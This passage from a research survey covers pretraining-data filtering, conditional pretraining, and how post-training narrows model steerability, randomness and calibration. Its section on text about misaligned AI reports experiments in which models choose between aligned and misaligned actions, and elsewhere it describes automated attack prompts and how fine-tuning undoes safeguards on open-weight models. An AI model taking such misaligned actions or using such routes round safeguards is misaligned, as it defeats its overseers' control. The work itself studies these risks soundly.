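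|---|---|---|---|
| Warning a fraud victim | Yes | Rarely | Probably not |
| Screening content | Yes | Sometimes, in outline | Probably not |
| Writing a villain | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Noticing its own false statement | Yes | No | No |
| Learning from bad examples | Helpful | No | Only if the model must produce them |

None of these tasks requires a disposition to lie or cause harm. They also don't show what kind of text a model must read to learn the concept. A history of propaganda explains deception, while a swindler's letter is an example of it, and a filter could remove one and keep the other.

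### Early experiments with toxicity filters

Developers have long filtered toxic text out of pretraining data. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes three common methods: blocking certain web addresses, searching for forbidden words, and scoring each document with a classifier.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured what models lose when such filters are applied. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of two public text collections, varying the text's age, subject matter or filtering. For the toxicity experiments, they removed every document that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments. They tried five thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3, and an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents. They then fine-tuned each model in the same way on each test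 task, so consistent differences in the results had to come from pretraining.

Removing toxic text made the models produce less of it. It also made them worse at recognizing toxicity and at answering questions on a wide range of subjects. The inverse filter improved results on some tasks.

The models may have gotten worse at question answering because the filter also removed good text, rather than because they lacked knowledge of toxicity. Books were among the best sources in the data but also had the highest toxicity scores. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites two studies from 2021 in which detoxifying the data removed dialects and mentions of minority groups. The loss of good text does not as easily explain why the models got worse at recognizing toxicity. That ability matters for content moderation, where a model has to detect toxic language that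 it should not write.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues did not test whether post-training could suppress the toxic output while keeping the better recognition. Li and colleagues asked whether toxic pretraining text might even make suppression easier.

Their reasoning starts from a shortage of space. A network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts cannot all be at right angles. This overlap is known as superposition. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

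Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose that the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Moving the activations 5 units away from toxicity then also moves them 4 units away from informality, and the model may start to sound stilted. With a cosine of 0.2, the side effect is only 1 unit.

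Li and colleagues tested how entanglement depends on the data by training tiny networks on three repeating patterns over the same four symbols. The networks had to represent 12 features in four-dimensional activations, so at least one pair of features had to have an absolute cosine of 0.43 or more. The researchers varied how often one of the patterns appeared and trained ten networks on each mixture. When the pattern was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As it became more common, their entanglement fell sharply toward the level of the other features, about 0.8. By analogy, a model trained on very little toxic text may represent toxicity along directions shared with more common concepts.

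#### The 4chan experiment

They then pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters, on a mix of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the data, in steps of 5. The amount of C4 text stayed constant, so no model did worse for lack of clean text. Each mixture contained between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens, and the researchers trained two models on each. General knowledge hardly changed. At equal numbers of training tokens, the models scored between 31.2 and 32.8 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25 per cent.

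Li and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. On average, the probes were roughly 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the clean model. This gain is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with very accurate probes, and steering relies on those heads.

For steering, they shifted the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity at three strengths. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts each from Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts. They also measured how badly each model predicted ordinary web text (its loss). Each cell of the table gives the result for the clean model first, then for the model with 10 per cent 4chan text.

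| Treatment | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

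Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but under every treatment it was less toxic. It was also less toxic after supervised fine-tuning, though by a smaller margin. Steering worked best when the training data contained 10 per cent 4chan text. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again but remained less toxic than the clean model.

The 4chan model loses part of its advantage when steering has similar side effects on the two models. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model raise the loss to about the same level, 2.88 and 2.85. At those settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Under weak steering, where both models have low loss, the 4chan model is less toxic on both benchmarks.

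The losses also fit poorly with the entanglement explanation. If the 4chan model represented toxicity more separately, steering should have damaged its other abilities less. Instead, strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. The same nominal strength may have been a stronger intervention in the 4chan model, which would explain both the greater damage and some of the greater drop in toxicity. The DPO results avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that toxic pretraining text can help.

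Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on both models. Strong steering reduced this to 46 per cent for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the 4chan model. With only 200 prompts, that difference between the models could be due to chance.

#### From toxicity to lying

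The optimum of 10 per cent may not hold for larger models or other data, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own by experiment. It is even less clear whether the result extends to lying. A reader can usually recognize an insult from its words, but "The meeting is on Tuesday" can be true, mistaken or a lie, depending on what the speaker believes. A model trained on more lies, with no sign that they were lies, might only learn more false sentences. To learn to distinguish lies from mistakes, it needs text that reveals what the speaker believed, such as a novel or a court judgment.

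### Removing dangerous facts

The case for filtering is much stronger when it targets a specialized body of facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They were concerned about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain.

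The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents, and a program flagged any pretraining document that contained at least two of them. The stronger of their two filters removed all flagged documents, or 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. In the final phase, the weaker filter used a classifier to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless. Filtering with this classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

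O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which has four-way multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the original test right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance on the second version and showed no apparent loss of knowledge outside biology.

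Retraining did not easily restore the knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models resisted relearning it better than models with safeguards added in post-training. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps or fewer consistently undo such safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing biology knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous material.

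#### What the prompt can restore

A filtered model can still use a dangerous fact that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, so filtering had removed facts but left the ability to answer questions about a passage.

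Circuit breaking impaired the models' use of dangerous biology even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering made the models more resistant to several attacks, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract.

This weakness could be useful to a company that runs a model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. A vaccine researcher would then get help from a model that had never memorized the subject.

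O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing facts with false ones by adding documents with deliberately wrong biology to the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

#### Anthropic's results

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small language model fine-tuned to recognize harmful documents scanned the pretraining data. Filtering lowered accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent and caused no significant drop on tests of ordinary ability.

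Anthropic describes this as a 33 per cent reduction because the lead over guessing, which gives 25 per cent, fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The absolute drop is 2.9 points. The unfiltered model had little knowledge to remove, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter would work on a model with much more.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to specify what to remove. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was slightly better at sorting artificial test documents, but when the researchers used it to double-check what the small model had flagged, filtering no longer reduced dangerous knowledge. Filtering can be more precise if it removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, reports that this works better in 1.8-billion-parameter models, using medical knowledge as a harmless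 stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

### Text about misaligned AI

Some researchers want to filter out examples of bad conduct as well as dangerous facts. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a forum post, proposes removing or rewriting text that shows deception or power-seeking, so that models never learn these behaviours. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic suggest a narrower filter for papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people or cheat in training. The worry is that a model asked to act as an AI assistant will predict what AI assistants do, and that much of the training text about them describes machines that betray people.

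Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text without documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as evil, which were about 9 per cent of the total. They trained others on the ordinary text plus artificial articles, stories and papers in which AI systems faced a high-stakes decision and chose either the misaligned action or the aligned one. These artificial documents made up about 1 per cent of the data.

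Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation, such as designing a successor, and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers had written artificial documents about the situations in questions drawn from articles, but not in questions drawn from textbooks. The last column of the table shows results after the models had gone through the same SFT and DPO, with a prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

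| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI added only near the end | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| AI text removed, aligned AI added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

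Filtering reduced misaligned choices, but adding examples of good behavior reduced them much more. In many of these examples, the AI considers the misaligned action and rejects it. Even the model in the last row, which was trained without most of the ordinary discussion of AI, could therefore have learned from them what a misaligned AI might do.

Text about misaligned AI had opposite effects after post-training, depending on when it appeared in training. When it was spread throughout pretraining, the base model made more misaligned choices on the article questions, but after post-training it made fewer than the model trained on ordinary text. When the text was added only in the last 9 per cent of base-model training, the model made more misaligned choices both before and after post-training. The lower rate after early exposure resembles Li and colleagues' result for toxicity. Tice and colleagues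 mention that work as a possible explanation, but they trained only one model in each condition, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between identical runs.

The questions are a simple test of disposition. Each one describes the misaligned action, so it doesn't test whether the model could have thought of the action or carried it out. The added documents about aligned AI lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points and did not protect against emergent misalignment.

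### Labelling bad text instead of removing it

Conditional pretraining keeps bad text but marks it. The developer scores each document and puts a label such as "toxic" or "non-toxic" in front. After training, the program starts each prompt with the good label. Without labels, a model's output distribution is a mixture:

π(y | x) = P(good | x) · π(y | x, good) + P(bad | x) · π(y | x, bad).

The good label selects the first part. Suppose that 30 per cent of the letters that begin "I have an offer for you" are frauds, and that the next claim is false in 90 per cent of the frauds and 5 per cent of the other letters. An unlabelled model should continue with a false claim 30.5 per cent of the time. The good label lowers this to 5 per cent. The bad label raises it to 90 per cent, which is useful to a novelist who wants a swindler's letter. Labelling errors weaken the separation. If a fifth of the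 frauds carry the good label, the rate of false claims under that label rises to about 12 per cent.

Google used a version of this method for its PaLM 2 model, adding control tokens based on toxicity scores to part of the data. Li and colleagues compared their approach with two kinds of label from Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023), a numerical toxicity score and a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. The labels lowered toxicity on Toxigen to 22.0 and 19.0, about half the clean model's 41.4. On RealToxicityPrompts they lowered it only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. Weakly steering the model trained on data with 10 per cent 4chan text gave lower toxicity than the labels on both tests, and a lower loss.

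Labels separate a model's disposition to behave badly from its ability to do so, which makes them a poor defence when the ability itself is dangerous. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic object that conditional training still teaches a model harmful knowledge, which a user might draw out with a clever prompt. A user of an open-weight model can type the bad label directly.

In *Safety Pretraining*, a 2025 paper, Maini and colleagues filter unsafe web text, rewrite some of it in a safer context and add examples of refusals. HyperAI, a website that summarizes research, lists a fourth step, which is to mark harmful text with tags.

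In the follow-up *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data and methods fixed and started the interventions after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the training tokens. Probes separated safe from harmful examples more cleanly when the interventions started earlier. Starting at the outset also made the models easier to steer toward safe text with a safety-focused decoding method. With ordinary sampling, however, later starts often gave the most robust models, especially after harmless fine-tuning. The models that distinguished safe from harmful text most clearly inside the network therefore did not always behave most safely.

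### Which knowledge is in dispute

The experiments behind "bad data leads to good models" and "filtering makes models safer" mostly concern different kinds of knowledge, though the two conclusions sound opposed. Li and colleagues studied the concept of toxicity and the disposition to produce it, while O'Brien and colleagues studied facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need exposure to bad text to resist general tendencies such as toxicity, which it can display without precise knowledge. Instructions for altering a virus are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a filter can keep a model from learning them.

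O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, which had been filtered for harmful text in general. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing examples of bad behaviour could still elicit it. This fits the suggested distinction, though the two projects also differed in their models and filters.

A developer could act on both findings by removing laboratory protocols from the training data and keeping histories of biological warfare. But an assistant that has learned no virology may fail to recognize a dangerous question about a virus. A separate classifier could screen such questions.

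Researchers still disagree over whether models should read bad behaviour itself or only text about it. Li and colleagues used raw 4chan posts, while Tice and colleagues got their best results with documents in which an AI considers a bad action and rejects it. Neither group compared the two kinds of text directly. One could do so by replacing the 4chan posts with an equal amount of writing that quotes and explains abuse, then measuring both the probes and the steered output.

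The answer also depends on who controls the finished model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the benefits of toxic text last only while the steering is on. A company that serves a model from its own computers can keep the steering on, but anyone who downloads the parameters can turn it off.

Filtering documents out of the training data worked for biology, but it is poorly suited to lying because deception appears throughout novels, news, history and ordinary conversation. Even a model that had read no lies could probably construct one, because explaining something well requires some idea of what the listener believes. Pretraining data can more plausibly change how often a model expects an AI assistant to lie than whether the model is able to lie, and that expectation is closer to what Tice and colleagues measured.

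## What narrowed models can no longer do when asked

After post-training, a model may stop expressing an opinion it learned about in pretraining, and this matters more if it also fails to express that opinion when asked. Suppose an assistant answers every question about holidays with a detailed itinerary. A traveller who prefers to improvise loses little if she can get a looser plan by asking for one, but she is stuck if the assistant gives her another detailed itinerary. Many tests of narrowing use prompts that ask for no particular view, so they measure only default behaviour.

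### Training toward one side of a disagreement

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured default behaviour and steerability separately. They took their questions from CDEval, which has 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural difference described by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, including individualism versus collectivism and a preference for structure versus comfort with uncertainty.

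For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, for 12 runs per training setting. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They trained the models only on two-option questions. For testing, they held out every question about work or family and a third of the questions on other subjects.

They ran three tests at intervals during training. In the default test, they ask a question neutrally and record which side the model picks. In the steering test, they tell the model to answer according to one side and then, separately, according to the other, and the model passes only if it follows both instructions. In the recognition test, they describe each side in turn and ask which answer expresses it, and the model must get both right. A model that guessed would pass a two-part test 25 per cent of the time, while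 one that gave the same answer both times would never pass.

| Llama-3.1 | Picks trained side by default | Follows both instructions | Recognizes both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition questions | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The default starts at 50 per cent only because the average combines runs toward opposite sides. Steerability had already dropped to 27 per cent after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The final results were almost the same for questions about work and family, which the models had not seen in training, so SFT had shifted a general preference, not just the answers to particular questions.

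A model can collapse to one answer by default and still be steerable towards others. After DPO, GPT-4.1 mini almost always picked the trained side by default, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. However, it still passed more than 80 per cent of the steering tests when trained with a strong penalty (β = 2), compared with fewer than 25 per cent with a weak one (β = 0.05).

In RLHF, weakening the penalty from β = 0.2 to β = 0.001 raised the share of default answers on the trained side from 52 to 92 per cent. (Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse of these values.) The share stayed high even when raters disagreed. When 75 per cent of the preference labels favoured the trained side, the share at the weakest penalty was 93 per cent, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55 to 45 split, the share was still 70 per cent. These RLHF figures are less reliable than the SFT ones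 because the test compares the probabilities of the letters A and B, and the trained models put on average only 13 to 41 per cent of their probability on those letters.

### "Can't" and "won't"

A model may fail a steering test because it can't recognize which answer matches the requested view, or because it recognizes the answer but doesn't follow the instruction. Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to separate these cases. Recognition also failed on most questions where steering failed, and only a small share of failures appeared to be the second kind.

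The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90 per cent after a few updates, and most models kept their trained default. They don't claim that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so training on one may simply improve performance on the other.

The low recognition score is also weak evidence that the model has forgotten the difference between the two sides. If it had forgotten and was guessing, it would score about 25 per cent, not 11. A score below chance suggests that the model often gave the same answer to both descriptions, as it did when told to take each side. The recognition and steering prompts differ only in the task, so a strong habit of picking the trained answer could make a model fail both tests even if it still knew the difference.

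Recognition did not always fall with steerability. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used political questions from Pew surveys on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. SFT toward one group lowered steerability from 46 to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent.

#### Answers in the model's own words

Llama-3.1 kept much more of this ability when it wrote its own answer instead of choosing between two options. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated the answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 means that the answer fully takes the requested side. When told to take the side that training discouraged, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 before SFT, 5.94 after 48 updates and 4.89 after 1,314. Even at 4.89, its answers leaned slightly toward the requested side, although the same model passed fewer than 1 per cent of the multiple-choice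 steering tests.

Free-form steerability therefore declined later and less steeply than the multiple-choice results suggest. Similarly, GPT-4.1 mini stayed easy to steer in free-form answers until its last two checkpoints.

Weakening the KL penalty made models harder to steer on multiple-choice questions but not on free-form essays. Free-form steerability fell as RLHF went on, but the final score, averaged over both instructions, was 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 with the weaker penalty of β = 0.001.

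Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided so they could attribute any loss to it. They say their experiments are not meant to describe deployed assistants, which learn from many kinds of examples and many values at once. They also ran each setting only once. A milder version of the problem probably does occur in practice, since Sorensen and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models on a wide range of tasks.

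### Stating 50–50 and producing it

Some requests call for a spread of answers, not a particular one. If many people ask an assistant to flip a coin, about half should get heads. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether models can do this. They measured the error as total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

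where P is the observed distribution and Q is the requested one. It is 0 when the two match and 1 when they have no outcomes in common.

Researchers asked GPT-4o 200 times to flip a fair coin once, at a temperature of 1. One side came up in about 195 of the 200 flips, so its share was 0.475 away from the expected 0.5. At that rate, if ten people each asked for a flip, all ten would get the same result 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for a fair coin. The researchers then asked the model to state the probabilities and had an ordinary program draw 200 flips from them. The error fell to 0.020, or a split of 104 to 96, which is well within the range of chance.

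Jang and colleagues tested eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time from five distributions. Some of these prompts told the model about its bias or gave it examples with the right proportions. The average error stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. One prompt asked the model to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For a 70–30 choice, this means answering A if the number is below 0.7 and B otherwise. The model followed that rule every time, but all the numbers it produced were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

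Asking for a 70–30 split even made the model more certain. Its odds of answering A over B were about 665 to 1 without the instruction and about 2.5 million to 1 with it. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it always answered B. The model apparently responded as if asked which answer was more likely. Getting a 70–30 split from odds of 2.5 million to 1 would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's service allows at most 2.

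The contrast between describing and sampling is weak evidence in these artificial tasks, because the model can describe the proportions by repeating them from the prompt. A test with real surveys is better evidence of what a model has learned. For 100 questions from Pew surveys, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer as each of 100 people described by age, sex, race, education, income and party. The pooled answers differed from the real results by 0.46 on average. When they asked the model once per question to estimate how the population would answer, the error was 0.22. The model therefore had some information about American opinion that its answers in character did not reflect, though an error of 0.22 is still large.

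### Lists that only look random

A model can also get the proportions right by writing many draws in one answer. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists of 20 coin flips, heads and tails came out nearly even. But the lists were almost identical from one request to the next, and heads and tails tended to alternate, so the model was constructing a balanced list rather than choosing each flip independently.

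West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found a similar pattern in other models. They compared the Llama-3.1 base models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions of each. One was Meta's instruction-tuned model, and the other three used SFT, DPO or the full training sequence from the open Tulu 3 recipe. When asked for ten random integers from 0 to 10, the post-trained models most often wrote ten different numbers, which uniform random sampling would produce only about once in 650 lists. The base models' lists most often had three repetitions, as they would under uniform random sampling.

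When West and Potts asked for a single integer, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base models' answers were much closer to uniform, although 7 was the most common there too. Post-training exaggerated an existing preference in these models, whereas text-davinci-002 had a different most common number from its base model. The larger models were less uniform than the smaller ones, both before and after post-training.

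#### Is post-training the cause?

Part of the difference between base and post-trained models could come from the chat template, so Jang and colleagues left it out of one experiment. They subtracted the parameters of the base model Qwen2.5-7B from those of its instruction-tuned version, then added different fractions of the difference back to the base model, always with the same plain prompt. The average error rose from 0.198 with none of the difference to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125 per cent. The parameter change was therefore enough to damage sampling without a chat template.

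Olmo 2, an earlier open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, had an error of 0.236 as a base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Further pretraining does not necessarily increase the error, since a version of Qwen2.5 with additional pretraining on code was at least as good at sampling as the original base model.

The title's "cannot" is too strong for some instruction-tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced a 70–30 split with an error of 0.02, lower than its base model's, though it failed on the other four distributions. Newer models also differ widely. When Jang and colleagues asked for a fair coin flip, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same side every time, while Gemini 3 Flash came within about 5 percentage points of an even split. When they asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always said 47, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers in 200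 answers, with the most common appearing 11 per cent of the time.

How randomly a model chooses can depend on the language of the question. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models choose among equivalent options, 50 times per question. Their randomness index is entropy divided by its maximum, so it is 1 for even choices and 0 for a model that always picks the same option. On text questions, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.784 in English and 0.179 in Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 0.1 in both. Zheng and colleagues told the models to answer without written reasoning and tested no base models, so their results do not show what caused the bias.

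### Games and poems

Predictable choices are a disadvantage against an opponent that can exploit them. West and Potts had models play rock paper scissors against a program that could see the model's probabilities and played the best reply to its most likely move. A player choosing uniformly at random would break even. The 70-billion-parameter base model's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 15 percentage points, compared with 21 for the version trained only with SFT and 50 for Meta's instruction-tuned version.

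In a second game, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. Random hiding would succeed 86 per cent of the time. The base model succeeded in 76 per cent of rounds, the SFT version in 53 per cent and Meta's version in 31 per cent. In rock paper scissors, the post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

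Poetry has no correct distribution, so West and Potts had people judge pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. They held four contests, each on a different subject, with five four-line poems from each of three 70-billion-parameter models. In all four contests, the base model wrote the poem ranked most original. It never won for pleasantness, and it won for overall preference once. Preference correlated moderately with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08).

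This agrees with the idea that training on people's preferences can make writing more pleasant without making it more original. But there were only four contests, and a contest rewards the best poem, not the typical one. The base model's poems had the worst median rank for overall preference. West and Potts also did not ask the post-trained models to be unusual or original, so the poems are better evidence of default style than of lost ability. The random-number and game tasks are closer to tests of ability, because a model must choose unpredictably to succeed at them.

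### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives each of 100 answers an 80 per cent chance of being right, about 80 of them should be. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident.

Pretraining encourages calibration because the model does best by giving each continuation the probability with which it occurs. Training for reward does not. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer A is right with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2. If it gives A with probability p, its chance of being right is

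0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

If answer A has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, a model that matches its probabilities to the evidence gives A with probability 0.8 and is right 68 per cent of the time. Reward is highest when the model gives A with probability 1, which raises its accuracy to 80 per cent but makes its probabilities overconfident.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described the pretrained model as highly calibrated and the post-trained one as less so. Jin and colleagues later linked overconfidence to entropy collapse in RLVR. They compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, correct solutions generally had higher probabilities. After GRPO, both probabilities rose and the gap narrowed, so a high probability became a less useful sign that a solution was correct.

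One experiment tested the link between entropy and overconfidence by adding a term to the objective that either rewarded or penalized entropy. Penalizing entropy made the models more overconfident, and stronger rewards for entropy reduced overconfidence further. Across the four settings compared, the models with the most severe entropy collapse were also the most overconfident.

Jin and colleagues present stronger evidence that the model became worse at distinguishing its good solutions from its bad ones than that it became poorly calibrated. They did not check whether stated or estimated confidence matched accuracy, which is the usual test of calibration. A model that gives every answer a probability of 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time is calibrated, even though those probabilities do not separate right answers from wrong ones. Some rise in probability was also justified,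 because training had made the model more accurate.

Jang and colleagues describe the failure to sample as a calibration problem too, since the probabilities in the model's output no longer match the ones requested. A user who gets the same answer ten times might think the model is confident because of evidence, when the repetition may only reflect a narrow output distribution.

### Knowledge that goes unused

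These failures seem to conflict with the evidence from weights and activations that models keep much of their knowledge after post-training. The conflict is smaller if a model can store knowledge that it no longer uses under certain prompts. For example, the collapsed Llama models could generate arguments for a view that they never selected, and GPT-4o could state a probability that its outputs did not match.

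The fast recovery of Dierking and colleagues' models also suggests that knowledge of the cultural perspectives remained, since learning them from nothing would probably have taken more training. Training on recognition questions also improved steerability on work and family, which those questions didn't cover. But recognition ended at 94 per cent, well above the original 76, so the additional training must have taught the models something new, if only how to answer that kind of question. Fast recovery alone therefore can't show how much knowledge remained before that training.

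Researchers could test this more directly by training a probe on the collapsed models' activations. They would describe one of the two views to the model, present both answers, and train the probe to identify which answer matches the description. If the probe succeeded on questions that the model got wrong, the model would still be computing the match but not using it in its answer. If the probe failed, the model might no longer be computing the match, or the probe might have missed it. Researchers would need to train the probe on every question with each of the two descriptions, since otherwise it could learn to identify the model's habitual answer, as Jayabahu's first probe probably did.

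Stored knowledge is little help to someone who cannot get the model to use it. But a developer might want a model that understands a harmful behaviour, such as lying, and does not produce it even when asked. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models came close to this. Dierking and colleagues' SFT runs reduced recognition along with steerability, at least in multiple-choice tests. If one-sided training toward honesty had the same effect, a model might become worse at spotting other people's lies as well as less likely to lie itself. Dierking and colleagues tested only reasonable disagreements, so their results do not show whether this would happen.

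## Methods that keep variety among good answers

A method for restoring variety should spread probability over the acceptable answers to a prompt while keeping bad answers as rare as ordinary post-training makes them. Raising entropy is not enough, because entropy can also rise when the model gives more false or harmful answers.

### Raising the temperature or the KL penalty

The easiest change is to sample at a higher temperature. If every answer were a single token, sampling at temperature T would raise each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to one. A developer can also strengthen the KL penalty by raising β. The table shows the effect of both changes on the four-answer example, with rewards of 1.1 for the common honest answer, 1 for the rare one, 0 for the falsehood and −1 for the harmful answer.

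| Setting | Common honest answer | Rare honest answer | Falsehood | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, temperature 1 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 0.00001 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| β = 0.1, temperature 2 | 0.784 | 0.213 | 0.003 | 0.000004 |
| β = 0.5, temperature 1 | 0.801 | 0.131 | 0.067 | 0.0005 |

A temperature of 2 triples the rare honest answer's probability, but it also makes the falsehood more than 200 times as common and the harmful answer about 150,000 times as common. These two answers stay rare only because training had already made them extremely rare. Raising β to 0.5 brings the falsehood back up to almost 7 per cent. No value of β can bring the ratio between the two honest answers below 5 to 1, the reference model's ratio.

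Real answers have many tokens, so a higher temperature gives a model many chances to go wrong. To find where this happens, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, took 100 arithmetic problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved correctly when it always chose the most likely token, and examined the positions where that token was a number. In one problem, the model correctly gave the price of a pair of football boots as 20 dollars. When they replaced 20 with 30, which the model might also have sampled, the final total was wrong.

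Their remedy is a linear classifier, trained on the model's activations, that predicts whether sampling the next token would lead to a wrong answer. The program takes the most likely token at risky positions and samples elsewhere. This gave a better balance between accuracy and variety among correct solutions than min-p sampling, a standard method that discards tokens much less likely than the top one. The advantage was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and grew above that. Training the classifier requires problems with checkable answers, so it is unclear how to train it for stories.

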